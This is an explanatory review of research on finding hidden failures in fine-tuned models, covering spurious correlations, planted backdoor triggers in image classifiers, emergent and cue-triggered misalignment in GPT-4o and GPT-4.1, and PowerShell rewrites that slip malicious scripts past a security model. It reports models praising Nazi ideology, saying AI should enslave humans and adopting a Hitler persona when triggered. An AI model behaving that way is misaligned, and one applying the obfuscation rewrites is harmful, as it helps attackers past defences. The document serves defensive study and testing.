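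That work is from 2022, and a later survey, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), lists it as the exception in a literature mostly about language models. In those models, *Bias after Prompting* (2025) measured gender stereotypes before and after instruction fine-tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The fine-tuning reduced the bias somewhat, but the biases before and after were almost perfectly correlated (above 0.98 for the Mistral and Falcon models). Biases can shrink and still correlate this strongly if they keep the same pattern.

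Fine-tuning can also add biases. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that a fine-tuned version of the language model Olmo-3-7B was biased on 35.8% of prompts, compared with 17.8% for its base model. The study scored each bias for depth. Deeper biases more often matched an answer the base model already preferred, while shallower ones more often involved a new answer that could be traced to a pattern in the fine-tuning data.

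There is also evidence that some biases don't carry over. *From Global to Local* (2025) studied CLIP, a type of model trained to match images with captions. When a pretrained model did better on images of lighter-skinned people, the model adapted from it did not necessarily do so. This is compatible with the yellow-square result because Salman and colleagues added one feature to an image and watched the output, whereas the CLIP study compared accuracy between groups, which depends on many features. A tester who knows only that the base model does worse on some group therefore can't assume the fine-tuned model will do the same.

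### Good features with the wrong weights

A high average score can hide a high error rate on a small group. When Kirichenko and colleagues compared methods on Waterbirds, the dataset of birds against artificial backgrounds, an ordinary fine-tuned classifier averaged 98.1% accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, but scored 74.9% on the worst group. Only 5% of the training images have a mismatched background, so getting a quarter of those wrong would lower the average by only 1.25 points. The gap was wider on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs used to test whether a classifier could recognise blond hair. Blond men made up 1% of the data. The classifier averaged 95.3% and scored 46.9% on the worst group.

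The usual remedy is to report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group. This requires knowing the groups and having enough images of each. The smallest Waterbirds group has 56 of the 4,795 training images, so a test set of 1,000 images drawn the same way would contain about 12 from it. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) notes that the Waterbirds held-out sets have a different distribution from the training set. A developer who sets aside part of the training data would not get this different distribution.

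The error is easy to reduce once somebody knows about it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the classifier's score for an image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a positive score means "waterbird", a waterbird contributes +2, and the background contributes +3 if it is water and −3 if it is land. A waterbird then scores 5 over water but −1 over land, where the classifier calls it a landbird. Against plain grey it scores 2 and is classified correctly. Retraining the last layer on images in which the background doesn't predict the bird might reduce the background's contribution to ±0.5. The waterbird over land would then score 1.5 and be classified correctly.

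In the actual experiment, this retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background is a useful clue on 95% of the images in that average. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The retraining used held-out images with equal numbers from each group, and reusing training images worked significantly worse.

The error in Waterbirds is only partly inherited. The base model, trained on ImageNet, probably already had features for both birds and backgrounds, but its reliance on the background came from the fine-tuning data. A probe for the bird would not reveal this reliance, but the last layer's weights can. Because that layer is linear, multiplying a feature's activation by its weight gives the feature's exact contribution to the score. Ranking features by contribution would put the background near the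 top, but a person would still have to recognise that the background should not determine the species.

Retraining the last layer works less well for some other errors. ImageNet classifiers tend to judge by texture where people judge by shape. When texture and shape conflicted, the network Kirichenko and colleagues started with followed shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with their original textures removed raised this to 34.0%, far below the 81.4% for a network trained only on such images.

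Salman and colleagues had a similar problem with the yellow square. They added it to images of every class in the new dataset so that it no longer predicted anything, but retraining only the last layer did not fully remove the bias. Training every layer on the same data did. They also took a network that had learned to guess age partly from gender and retrained its last layer on equal numbers of old and young men and women, but it was still biased towards predicting "old" for men. The base models may have learned features that mix the two properties, such as an old face and a male one, and changing the last layer's weights cannot separate properties that are combined in a single feature.

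*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) repeated the Waterbirds experiment and got a similar improvement, from 72.86% to 92.55%. It also tested the method on photographs of skin lesions, where the spurious feature was a patch. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.38% to 85.84%, but accuracy on benign lesions without one dropped significantly. The study questions whether retraining removes all the unwanted features. A better worst-group score can't show whether it does, because the groups are defined by a spurious feature the researchers already know about.

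### Rare misses in an injury classifier

Corrective training can make a type of failure harder to find without eliminating it. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a language model with 304 million weights to recognise when a new sentence in a story describes an injury to a character. They wanted to use it to filter a story-writing model's output and let no injuries through.

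The researchers began with 166,210 labelled story snippets. They then used adversarial training, which means finding inputs that fool the model and adding them to its training data. Contractors first wrote passages that described injuries but that the classifier scored as safe. GPT-3 then paraphrased these to produce more. In the last round, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the words most likely to affect the classifier's score and suggested replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score.

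To measure progress on ordinary data, the researchers collected another 100,033 snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original classifier missed 2 of them, and the classifiers trained on adversarial examples missed 2 or 3. These low rates were possible because the filter was strict, which also made it reject about a quarter of harmless snippets. The researchers also measured how long contractors took to find an injury that the classifier missed.

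| Classifier | Average time without the tool | Average time with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After all three kinds of adversarial examples | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the search time but made no visible difference on ordinary data. With 2 misses in 2,447, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the ordinary test would probably not have detected even a halving of the true rate. The longer search times don't prove that the rate fell, either. Contractors tend to reuse tricks that work, and the classifier may have learned to spot those tricks without getting better at recognising injuries in general.

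To find out where the remaining failures came from, Ziegler and colleagues tested the snippets that fooled the final classifier on the earlier classifiers. The snippets worked nearly as well on those, which suggests that most of these failures were there before adversarial training. The failures that contractors found in the final classifier also seemed less serious, although this rests on one researcher's ratings of ten snippets per classifier. In one of the worst, the text only implied that a character's father had died. However, the researchers could still use the tool to write descriptions of direct injuries that the final classifier missed.

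The tool saved 35% to 40% of the contractors' time, but it isn't clear how much of that came from looking inside the model, because Ziegler and colleagues did not test the highlighting and the ranking of replacement words separately. The highlighting uses the gradient of the score with respect to each word's representation, so it needs access to the weights. The ranking needs only the classifier's score for each candidate, so it is a form of behavioural testing. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to avoid many of these mistakes.

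### Misbehaviour that spreads from narrow training

Fine-tuning can produce failures that the base model never showed and that the new data doesn't contain. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads a language model to behave badly on unrelated prompts. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it.

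The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks, as expected. The researchers also asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and another model scored the answers for harm. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including praise for Nazi ideology and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model, and close to zero for weaker models.

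These models usually kept refusing openly harmful requests, so a safety test consisting of such requests could miss the problem. Stopping training early doesn't seem to be a solution, because in an open Qwen model, the insecure-code versions began to show more misalignment than the secure-code ones after about 40 training steps, while performance on the coding task was still improving.

Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues take this as a sign that the apparent intention behind the answers matters as well as their content. Several groups have since linked the effect to internal features that represent a kind of persona.

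Other researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment with different data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, and the model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists further replications with bad medical advice and with examples of cheating on tasks. It also cites the objection that training on only narrow data is unrealistic, since developers normally mix in many ordinary examples.

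Fine-tuning can create errors even when none of the training examples are bad. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that were appropriate in their own setting, then tested them in settings where the same behaviour was wrong. On questions about gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. Checking each training example for bad behaviour would not have prevented this.

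### Failures that return when a prompt resembles the training data

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests that emergent misalignment and its removal are both brittle effects that depend on superficial properties of the data. The paper found that 40 examples of safe financial advice were enough to sharply reduce misaligned answers, and that the model then stayed aligned through another attempt to misalign it. But the safe examples were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers controlled for this difference, they could misalign the model again.

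Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that corrective training can also leave misbehaviour that the standard questions don't detect. In one experiment, they trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. In another, they trained on the insecure code first and the conversations afterwards. They then asked the eight open questions both normally and with a cue that resembled the insecure training data, such as an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

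| Model and fine-tuning data | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code only | Coding context | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversations | Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 ordinary conversations | Python string | Near zero | 0.41% |
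| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Teaching materials | Near zero | 7.1% |

The misbehaviour that returns is still broad. A coding cue can bring out harmful advice on subjects unrelated to code. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad data both changes the model's general tendencies and teaches it tendencies tied to particular contexts. Corrective training may remove most of the general change while leaving some of the context-specific tendencies.

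Models trained on insecure code requested for teaching, one of the earlier controls, had looked safe on the standard questions. But GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave misaligned answers when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time, so the earlier conclusion may hold better for some models than for others.

Training on ordinary conversations afterwards worked much better than mixing them in. The remaining 0.41% is about ten of some 2,400 answers, all on two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o had none, but an effect this small could easily change with different questions.

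Inoculation prompting can leave stronger traces. It adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour look requested, in the hope that the model won't learn it as a default. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with a dataset that included 90 answers matching details of Hitler's life, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt used that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt at test time, seven of the ten gave that name in at most 1% of answers. When the researchers put the training instruction back, the rate was close to 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often set off the persona, though results varied widely between training runs. With a differently worded inoculation instruction,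 only prompts that closely matched it set off the persona.

The experiments used small, artificial datasets, and two changes that made training more like commercial practice reduced the problem. In a test that trained models to answer trivia questions falsely, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's cut misalignment under the original instruction from 21.6% to 11.6%. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. But Dubiński and colleagues cite a more realistic Anthropic experiment on models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment on chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model carried out tasks.

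A tester who knows the cue needs far fewer answers to detect misalignment. For GPT-4o trained on the 20% mixture, about 12 answers in the Python format would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer, while the ordinary questions would require roughly 750 or more. Dubiński and colleagues point out that a tester who has not seen the training data is unlikely to guess the cue. Trying every possible cue may also be impractical.

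## The case for feature-directed search in image classifiers

The main argument for feature-directed search is that a tester may be able to work out what sets off a failure from a model's features, even when they can't guess it. A test set can only reveal failures on the kinds of image somebody collected, and it doesn't explain those failures. A feature suggests a cause, and the tester can then find or build other images that share it, including combinations nobody has photographed.

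Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, looked for things that would make an ImageNet classifier label a bee as a fly. Their method produced images containing brightly coloured circles, which reminded the researchers of traffic lights. They then pasted a picture of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee, a combination few people would think to put in a test set. The classifier went from 55% confident that the photograph showed a bee to 97% confident that it showed a fly.

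### From a synthetic patch to a natural image

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to fool a model. The usual kind changes many pixels slightly, which looks like noise to a person and gives no clue to the cause. Casper and colleagues instead used an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers (a latent code) into a realistic picture. Their method has five steps:

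1. Choose a source class, such as bee, and a target class, such as fly.
2. Generate a small patch, paste it at random positions into many source images, and run the classifier on them.
3. Adjust the latent code inside the generator so that the classifier becomes more confident in the target class, and repeat.
4. Look at the finished patches and decide which natural objects they resemble.
5. Paste photographs of those objects into source images and check whether the classifier now gives the target class.

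The third step minimises the average, over source images x, transformations t and positions l, of

L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y) + R(A(x, δ, t, l))

Here δ is the change to the latent code, A produces the image with the patch in it, and C is the classifier. L is small when the classifier is confident in the target class y. R penalises noisy patches, and can also include terms that penalise patches for looking unrealistic or like the target class, since a patch that shows a fly would be uninformative if the target class is fly. Because of the averaging, the same patch has to work on bees in general, not just in one photograph.

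The last step is to confirm the result with natural pictures. A synthetic patch might work because of some pattern that people can't see, in which case a real traffic light would have no effect. For nearly every pair of classes, the researchers tried no more than ten natural pictures, and they displayed the six source images, out of 50, on which each picture worked best. These examples show that such failures exist but not how common they are.

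A person still had to interpret the patches. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell automated this step in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022), with a method called SNAFUE. It makes ten synthetic patches for a pair of classes and records the activations that these patches and roughly a quarter of a million natural images produce in the classifier's second-to-last layer. It then takes the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of a synthetic patch, leaving out any that the classifier already associates with the target class. It pastes each of them into 50 source images and keeps the ten natural images that most raise the classifier's confidence in the target class.

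SNAFUE reproduced all nine earlier attacks of this kind on ImageNet classifiers that the researchers knew of. They then ran it on 5,000 pairs of classes that the classifier tends to confuse. Of the 50,000 natural images it selected, 6.9% caused the intended error at least half the time. Some of the failures are easy to describe. Adding a cat makes the classifier label an envelope as a carton, and adding a young child makes it label a bicycle built for two as a tricycle.

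For comparison, Casper and colleagues pasted in pieces of real target-class images, screened the same way, and 10.4% of those succeeded. So images that don't look like the target class worked about two-thirds as often as pieces of the target class. A tester deciding whether to use SNAFUE would want to know how often natural images succeed when chosen without the synthetic patches, which this comparison doesn't show.

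The method worked much less well on classes with little in common. The researchers tried to make the classifier label clothing as traffic-related objects, because such an error might make a car's vision system miss a pedestrian. Only 1 of 1,000 natural images succeeded on at least half of the source images, although for 87 of the 100 class pairs, at least one image succeeded at least once.

### Twelve planted triggers

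To score these tools, researchers need a classifier with failures they already know about. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve trojans, another name for backdoors. They took a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it for two passes over the training set after altering a small share of the images. Its accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points. The trojans were of three types:

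- Four patch trojans respond to a small picture pasted into the image. A smiley emoji, for example, makes the classifier answer "bullfrog". They work 92% to 98% of the time.
- Four style trojans respond to the look of the whole image. A piggy bank redrawn in the style of jellybeans becomes a "ruler". They work 82% to 100% of the time.
- Four natural-feature trojans respond to an object that happens to be in the photograph. A fork makes the classifier answer "cicada". They work 31% to 43% of the time.

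The researchers compared nine feature-synthesis methods, which build or select images that push the classifier towards the target class. For each method, 100 people looked at ten of these images per trojan and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table shows average results for some of the methods on each type of trojan.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural features | All twelve |
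|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-level adversaries | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| The same, with a fine-tuned generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Images that maximise the target class's output | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Images that maximise single inner neurons | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| All nine methods together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The feature-level methods did well on natural features, but none of the nine methods in the table beat guessing by a meaningful margin on styles. The best on styles, an older trojan detector called TABOR, averaged 27%, and Casper and colleagues conclude that none succeeded.

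Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's answer, did worse, although they are among the most widely studied tools for explaining image classifiers. Casper and colleagues gave 16 saliency methods images that already contained a patch trigger and measured how closely the highlighted area matched it. Most struggled to beat an edge detector, which finds outlines without using the classifier. The researchers single out occlusion as the exception. It covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, so it doesn't need access to the classifier's internals. The scores of saliency and synthesis methods aren't directly comparable because the tests were different, but the saliency methods had the advantage of being given images that contained the trigger.

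The benchmark makes the search easier than it would be in practice. The synthesis methods were aimed at the right target class, whereas a tester looking for unknown failures might have to repeat the search for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The tester also wouldn't have a list of eight possible triggers. Casper and colleagues add that classifiers tend to learn trojans strongly, so real failures may be harder to find.

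The methods also did best on the trojans that a tester could most easily have found without them. To plant each natural-feature trojan, the researchers changed the labels of about 1 in 1,500 training images. If forks are equally common in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, about 33 images contain one, and the classifier labels about ten of these as cicadas. Sorting the validation errors by the objects in each image might reveal this. The patch triggers fit the argument for feature-directed search better, since an ordinary test set wouldn't contain them. People identified these triggers about half the time with feature-level adversaries, and somewhat more often with images that maximise the target class's output.

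Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe a follow-up competition in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. They report that one entry beat the earlier record of 49%, and that between the benchmark and the competition, several methods had helped people identify all the patch and natural-feature trojans, but not the style trojans. The organisers also hid four more natural-feature trojans and gave contestants no list of options to choose from. Two of the five entries found all four triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. An entry that used SNAFUE found only the spoon.

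Both of the fully successful entries compared the trojaned classifier with a clean one. One of them, TextCAVs, starts with words. It uses CLIP, the model trained to match images with captions, to turn a word such as "spoon" into a list of numbers. A linear layer then converts this list into a direction v in the activations of the classifier under test. The classifier's sensitivity to the word, for a class c, is

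S = v · ∇s_c

where ∇s_c is the gradient of the class's score with respect to the activations. A large S means that adding a little "spoon" to the activations raises the score for, say, "lawn mower". TextCAVs computes S for a long list of words in both classifiers and ranks the words by the difference. This is a form of model diffing, and a developer who has fine-tuned a classifier will usually have the base model to compare it with. TextCAVs can only find a trigger that is on its list of words, but a language model can make the list long.

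Using internal activity to guide testing doesn't always help. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold. The idea is that inactive neurons, like code that a program's tests never run, may hide untested behaviour. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that increasing coverage led to tests that detected fewer errors and looked less natural. This is a good reason not to treat neuron activity as a goal in itself, but it is weaker evidence against feature-directed search, in which the tester picks a feature because it seems to cause errors. Still, picking the right neurons is also hard. In the trojan benchmark, images that maximise inner neurons helped people less than images that maximise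 the target class's output.

### Grouping errors that a test set already contains

With a set of labelled images, a tester can find errors just by running the classifier. Working out what the errors have in common is harder, and features can help with this as well.

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method called Barlow. It passes every image through a second classifier trained to resist small adversarial changes, because people find the features of such robust classifiers easier to recognise. For each class, Barlow picks the 20 features that give the most information about whether the classifier under test gets an image wrong. It then fits a small decision tree, which divides the images by whether a feature is above or below a cut-off, and reports the groups with the most errors. A person works out what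 a feature responds to by looking at the images in which it is strongest, along with heatmaps and versions of the images that exaggerate the feature.

An ordinary ImageNet classifier gets 30.85% of purses wrong. Barlow found a feature that seems to respond to buckles. Purses on which this feature is weak have an error rate of 41.79% and account for 64% of all errors on purses. These figures imply that this group makes up about 47% of purses and that the error rate on the rest is about 21%. So the classifier gets purses without a visible buckle wrong about twice as often as those with one. Barlow usually found groups with error rates more than 10 points above average in about 60% or more of the classes.

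But purses without buckles may also differ in other ways, such as their shape or how people photograph them. Singla and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational and suggest testing specific changes to the images as a next step. Editing the buckle out of some photographs would test more directly whether it matters.

Other methods group images by their embeddings, lists of numbers that a network computes so that similar images end up close together. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses embeddings from a model trained on both images and text. It clusters the images, taking into account which ones the classifier gets wrong, and then finds text that describes each cluster. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) looks for a single direction in the embedding space along which errors become more common, and describes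 the images furthest along it. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023) point out in *PRIME* that this method finds only one kind of failure per class.

Rezaei and colleagues also question whether images that are close together in an embedding space have something describable in common. In CLIP's embeddings of celebrity photographs from CelebA, two photographs that shared at least five labelled attributes had a 34% chance of being further apart than two random ones. The clusters can therefore mix unrelated images, and their descriptions may make little sense. When Rezaei and colleagues ran Domino on a classifier's errors on foxes, the descriptions included "a photo of the titanic sinking".

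PRIME starts by using a tagging model to list the objects and properties in each image, then tries combinations of up to four tags. It reports a combination as a failure group if enough images have all of the tags, the classifier's accuracy on those images is well below its average for the class, and dropping any one tag gives a group that is noticeably easier to classify.

The researchers tested PRIME on fine-tuned classifiers, including one for Waterbirds, a dataset in which backgrounds usually predict the bird. Accuracy on landbirds was 87.4% overall but 62.5% on images tagged "black" and "sea". Accuracy on waterbirds was 33.0% overall and 6.7% on images tagged "stem". The tags fit the known reliance on backgrounds, but a tester could see without PRIME that the classifier gets two-thirds of waterbirds wrong. On CelebA, PRIME again found a problem that the researchers already knew about.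 They had fine-tuned a classifier to tell young people from old ones, and deliberately biased it towards young women and old men. It recognised 80% of young people as young, but only 32% of those with a beard.

PRIME's results on Living17, a set of animal photographs taken from ImageNet, are more informative because nobody had planted the errors. The fine-tuned classifier's accuracy on apes was about 86%, but it fell to 41% on new ape images tagged "black", "hang" and "branch". With any two of the tags it was 55% to 56%, and with any one, 69% to 73%. PRIME found 132 failure groups in this dataset, and for 86% of them, accuracy on new images was still at least 25 percentage points below average. Checking groups on new images matters because a search through many tag combinations will turn up some that look bad by chance.

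Finding a real group of errors doesn't help if people misunderstand it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 people and a model that detects objects in everyday photographs. They showed participants 40 groups of images from Domino and a similar method, PlaneSpot, along with groups of randomly chosen errors for comparison. For each group, participants described the kind of image on which they thought the model did badly. The researchers then collected up to 40 new images matching each description and measured the model's accuracy on them.

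Participants' descriptions were more likely to be correct for groups from Domino or PlaneSpot than for random errors, so grouping helped somewhat. But some descriptions were still wrong, and people often described the same group differently. The number of images in a group that fitted a description was not significantly associated with whether the description was correct. For example, a person may see 20 missed stop signs, notice that 15 are in snow and conclude that snow is the problem, even if the model detects most other stop signs in snow.

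This weakens the evidence from earlier studies that tested only whether people could describe the groups. In Barlow's user study, all 14 machine-learning practitioners could describe at least one of the two sets of failures they inspected, and most thought the method could give valuable insights. But as Johnson and colleagues note, the study didn't check whether the practitioners' ideas about the failures were correct. It is also hard to tell from the comparison with random errors how much the embeddings contribute, because a tester could sort errors in other ways, such as by tag.

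### Reading the classifier's own features

Barlow, Domino and PRIME use the tested classifier's answers and a second model that describes the images. They don't read the classifier's own features, so they are closer to behavioural testing. Singla and colleagues note that the features Barlow uses can be considered attributes of the data, and not necessarily part of what the tested classifier represents. Because Domino needs only answers from the tested model, people can use it on a commercial model that they can only query. However, these methods may miss a failure if the classifier relies on something that the second model doesn't represent.

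*FailSAE* (2026) allows a comparison between predicting a model's errors from its activations and predicting them from the image alone. Ma, Liu and Zhu used CLIP as a classifier without fine-tuning, having it match each image to a list of class names. They then trained a predictor to classify each of CLIP's answers as correct, an ordinary error, an error caused by image corruption (such as blurring) or an error caused by an adversarial attack.

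The researchers first train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 49,152 features on CLIP's activations. They then freeze the SAE and train the predictor on its features, keeping only the 300 strongest for each image. Finally, they train the SAE and the predictor together, so that the features become more useful for predicting errors. The table shows how often predictors with different inputs chose the correct category out of the four.

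| What the predictor reads | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's activations, without an SAE | 80.7% | 68.7% | 63.5% |
| SAE features, without the joint training | 85.8% | 71.0% | 66.5% |
| SAE features, with the joint training (FailSAE) | 88.0% | 76.3% | 73.0% |
| The image alone (SuperMentor) | 86.4% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

The SAE improved on the raw activations by 2 to 5 points before the joint training, which added another 2 to 7. Some of the second gain may come from extra data, because the joint training used a further 5% of the labelled examples. SuperMentor, an earlier method that doesn't read CLIP's activations, did better than the predictors that used raw activations or an SAE without joint training. FailSAE beat SuperMentor by 1.6 points on the two smaller datasets and by 0.5 on ImageNet. The gap was wider on the simpler task of telling errors from correct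 answers. On ImageNet, FailSAE ranked a random error as riskier than a random correct answer 81.4% of the time, compared with 77.6% for SuperMentor. So the model's own activations seem to help a little, but only after considerable extra training.

FailSAE predicts errors on the images it is given but doesn't generate new images to test. A tester could use it to decide which unlabelled images to check first. Its features are less useful for understanding the errors. Ma and colleagues found that when CLIP was wrong, fewer of its most active features were specific to one class and more were ambiguous or related to style. This is roughly what one would expect when a model fails to recognise an object, and it doesn't help a tester choose which objects to try next.

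Few of these studies tested fine-tuned classifiers, and those that did either planted the errors or used another model's features.

| Method or study | Classifier tested | Fine-tuned for the study? | Whose features the search reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | ImageNet classifier | No | A separate robust classifier's |
| Feature-level adversaries and SNAFUE | ImageNet classifier | No | The tested classifier's |
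| Trojan benchmark | ImageNet classifier with planted trojans | Yes | The tested classifier's, for the feature-synthesis methods |
| PRIME | Waterbirds, CelebA and Living17 classifiers, among others | Yes | A tagging model's |
| FailSAE | CLIP | No | The tested model's |

PRIME's results on Living17 are the best evidence here that describing images by their features can reveal unplanned failures in a fine-tuned classifier, but they don't show that the tester has to examine the classifier's internals. The trojan benchmark shows that a classifier's own features can help people find triggers added by fine-tuning, at least when the trigger is an object and the tester knows which class it makes the classifier predict. None of these studies used a fine-tuned classifier's own features to find an error that nobody had planted.

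## A security classifier whose hidden weakness an internal test pointed to

Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a language model that Cisco released in 2025 for security analysts, has a weakness that nobody planted. It can recognise a malicious script but miss it after a small rewrite that doesn't change what the script does. In June 2026, Cisco published research on this weakness by Ryan Fetterman, one of its security researchers. He compared the model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general chat model from Meta. Fetterman argues that a test of a model's internals can show which commands an attacker could disguise, before anyone has written a disguised script.

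The scripts are in PowerShell, a command language that administrators use to manage Windows computers and attackers use to take them over. Fetterman studied seven families of scripts. Each family has its own indicator, a command or option that is common in malicious scripts but also appears in harmless ones. For example, Invoke-WebRequest fetches something from a web address, and Invoke-Expression runs text as a command. The models had to label each script malicious or benign, which they could not do reliably from the indicator alone.

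### Two models with a common ancestor

Cisco and Meta each made a chat model from Llama 3.1-8B, which has no chat training. Fetterman calls Meta's chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the base model, but Cisco did not start from it. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco trained Llama 3.1-8B further on about 5.1 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of security text. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes how example answers and preference training then turned the result into a chat model. A difference between the two chat models could therefore come from Cisco's security text, Cisco's chat training or Meta's chat training.

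Cisco did not train the model specifically for this task. Cisco says it fine-tuned the model for general security knowledge, and Kassianik and colleagues write that they did not design or optimise their model for coding. Weerawardhena and colleagues also avoided teaching new security knowledge during chat training. So the weakness probably doesn't come from overfitting to a labelled set of PowerShell scripts, as it might in an ordinary classifier.

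Comparing the two models as they were before chat training would isolate the effect of the security text. Such models don't follow instructions reliably, but Kassianik and colleagues tested theirs by putting five worked examples in each prompt, and that might work here too.

### A shared route through the network

Fetterman began with 2,556 labelled scripts. He paired malicious scripts with benign ones from the same family and of similar length, which gave 380 candidate pairs. He kept the 293 pairs in which the classifier labelled both scripts correctly. Half of these pairs are from one family, DownloadFile, and the smallest family has seven.

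Fetterman used activation patching between the two scripts in each pair. The outcome measure is the margin,

m = score("malicious") − score("benign")

where the scores are the model's raw outputs for the two answers. The odds that the model gives to "malicious" over "benign" are eᵐ, so a margin of 0 means it is undecided.

The patching tests pointed to a route that starts at an attention head in the first layer and continues through a few heads in layer 12. Patching the smallest version of this route, which includes three of the later heads, changed the model's answer in about 30% of pairs, ranging from none of the seven -EncodedCommand pairs to half of the Invoke-Expression pairs. Fetterman also ablated groups of heads to see which ones the model needed. One more head in layer 12 mattered in some of the ablations, but including it weakened the patching results, so he treated it as a supporting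 head and left it out of the core route.

Llama uses the same early head and the same late layer, but the heads that matter most in that layer differ between the two models. The simplest explanation is that both models inherited the route from their common ancestor. This fits the circuit studies in which fine-tuning reused existing components.

Fetterman also concludes that security training concentrated the route in fewer heads. He patched three versions of the route, from most compact to broadest, on 74 pairs. In Foundation-Sec, the compact version changed 24 answers, and the two broader ones changed about 25 each. In Llama, the three versions changed 11, 18 and 36 answers.

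Counting changed answers probably exaggerates this contrast. Llama's margins on malicious scripts are much larger, so changing its answer takes a larger shift in margin. Measured by the average change in margin, Llama's compact route had 79% of the effect of its broadest one (4.87 points compared with 6.16). Llama's route therefore looks fairly concentrated too, and the evidence that the two models share a route is stronger than the evidence that fine-tuning concentrated it.

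### Nineteen missed rewrites

To test for evasion, Fetterman took malicious scripts that the model had labelled correctly and rewrote them without changing their behaviour. Each rewrite had to preserve details such as the web addresses, the arguments and the programs that the script starts. Direct rewrites include replacing a command's name with its alias, an official short form. Reconstruction rewrites make the script assemble a command or a string from pieces as it runs. The last group changes only the letter case, which PowerShell ignores in command names.

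| Type of rewrite | Rewritten scripts | Missed by Foundation-Sec | Missed by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, including aliases | 44 | 6 | 0 |
| Reconstruction | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| Letter case | 63 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 153 | 19 | 0 |

Foundation-Sec's misses were concentrated in a few rewriting techniques. It missed all four scripts in which an alias replaced Invoke-WebRequest, all four that reconstructed Invoke-Expression in a particular way, and all four that wrote Invoke-Expression in alternating upper and lower case. It also missed all four scripts in one group that changed the case of IEX, the short form of Invoke-Expression. The other three misses were one script that wrote Invoke-Expression in lower case and two that called a download function indirectly. It missed none of the 127 scripts produced with the remaining techniques.

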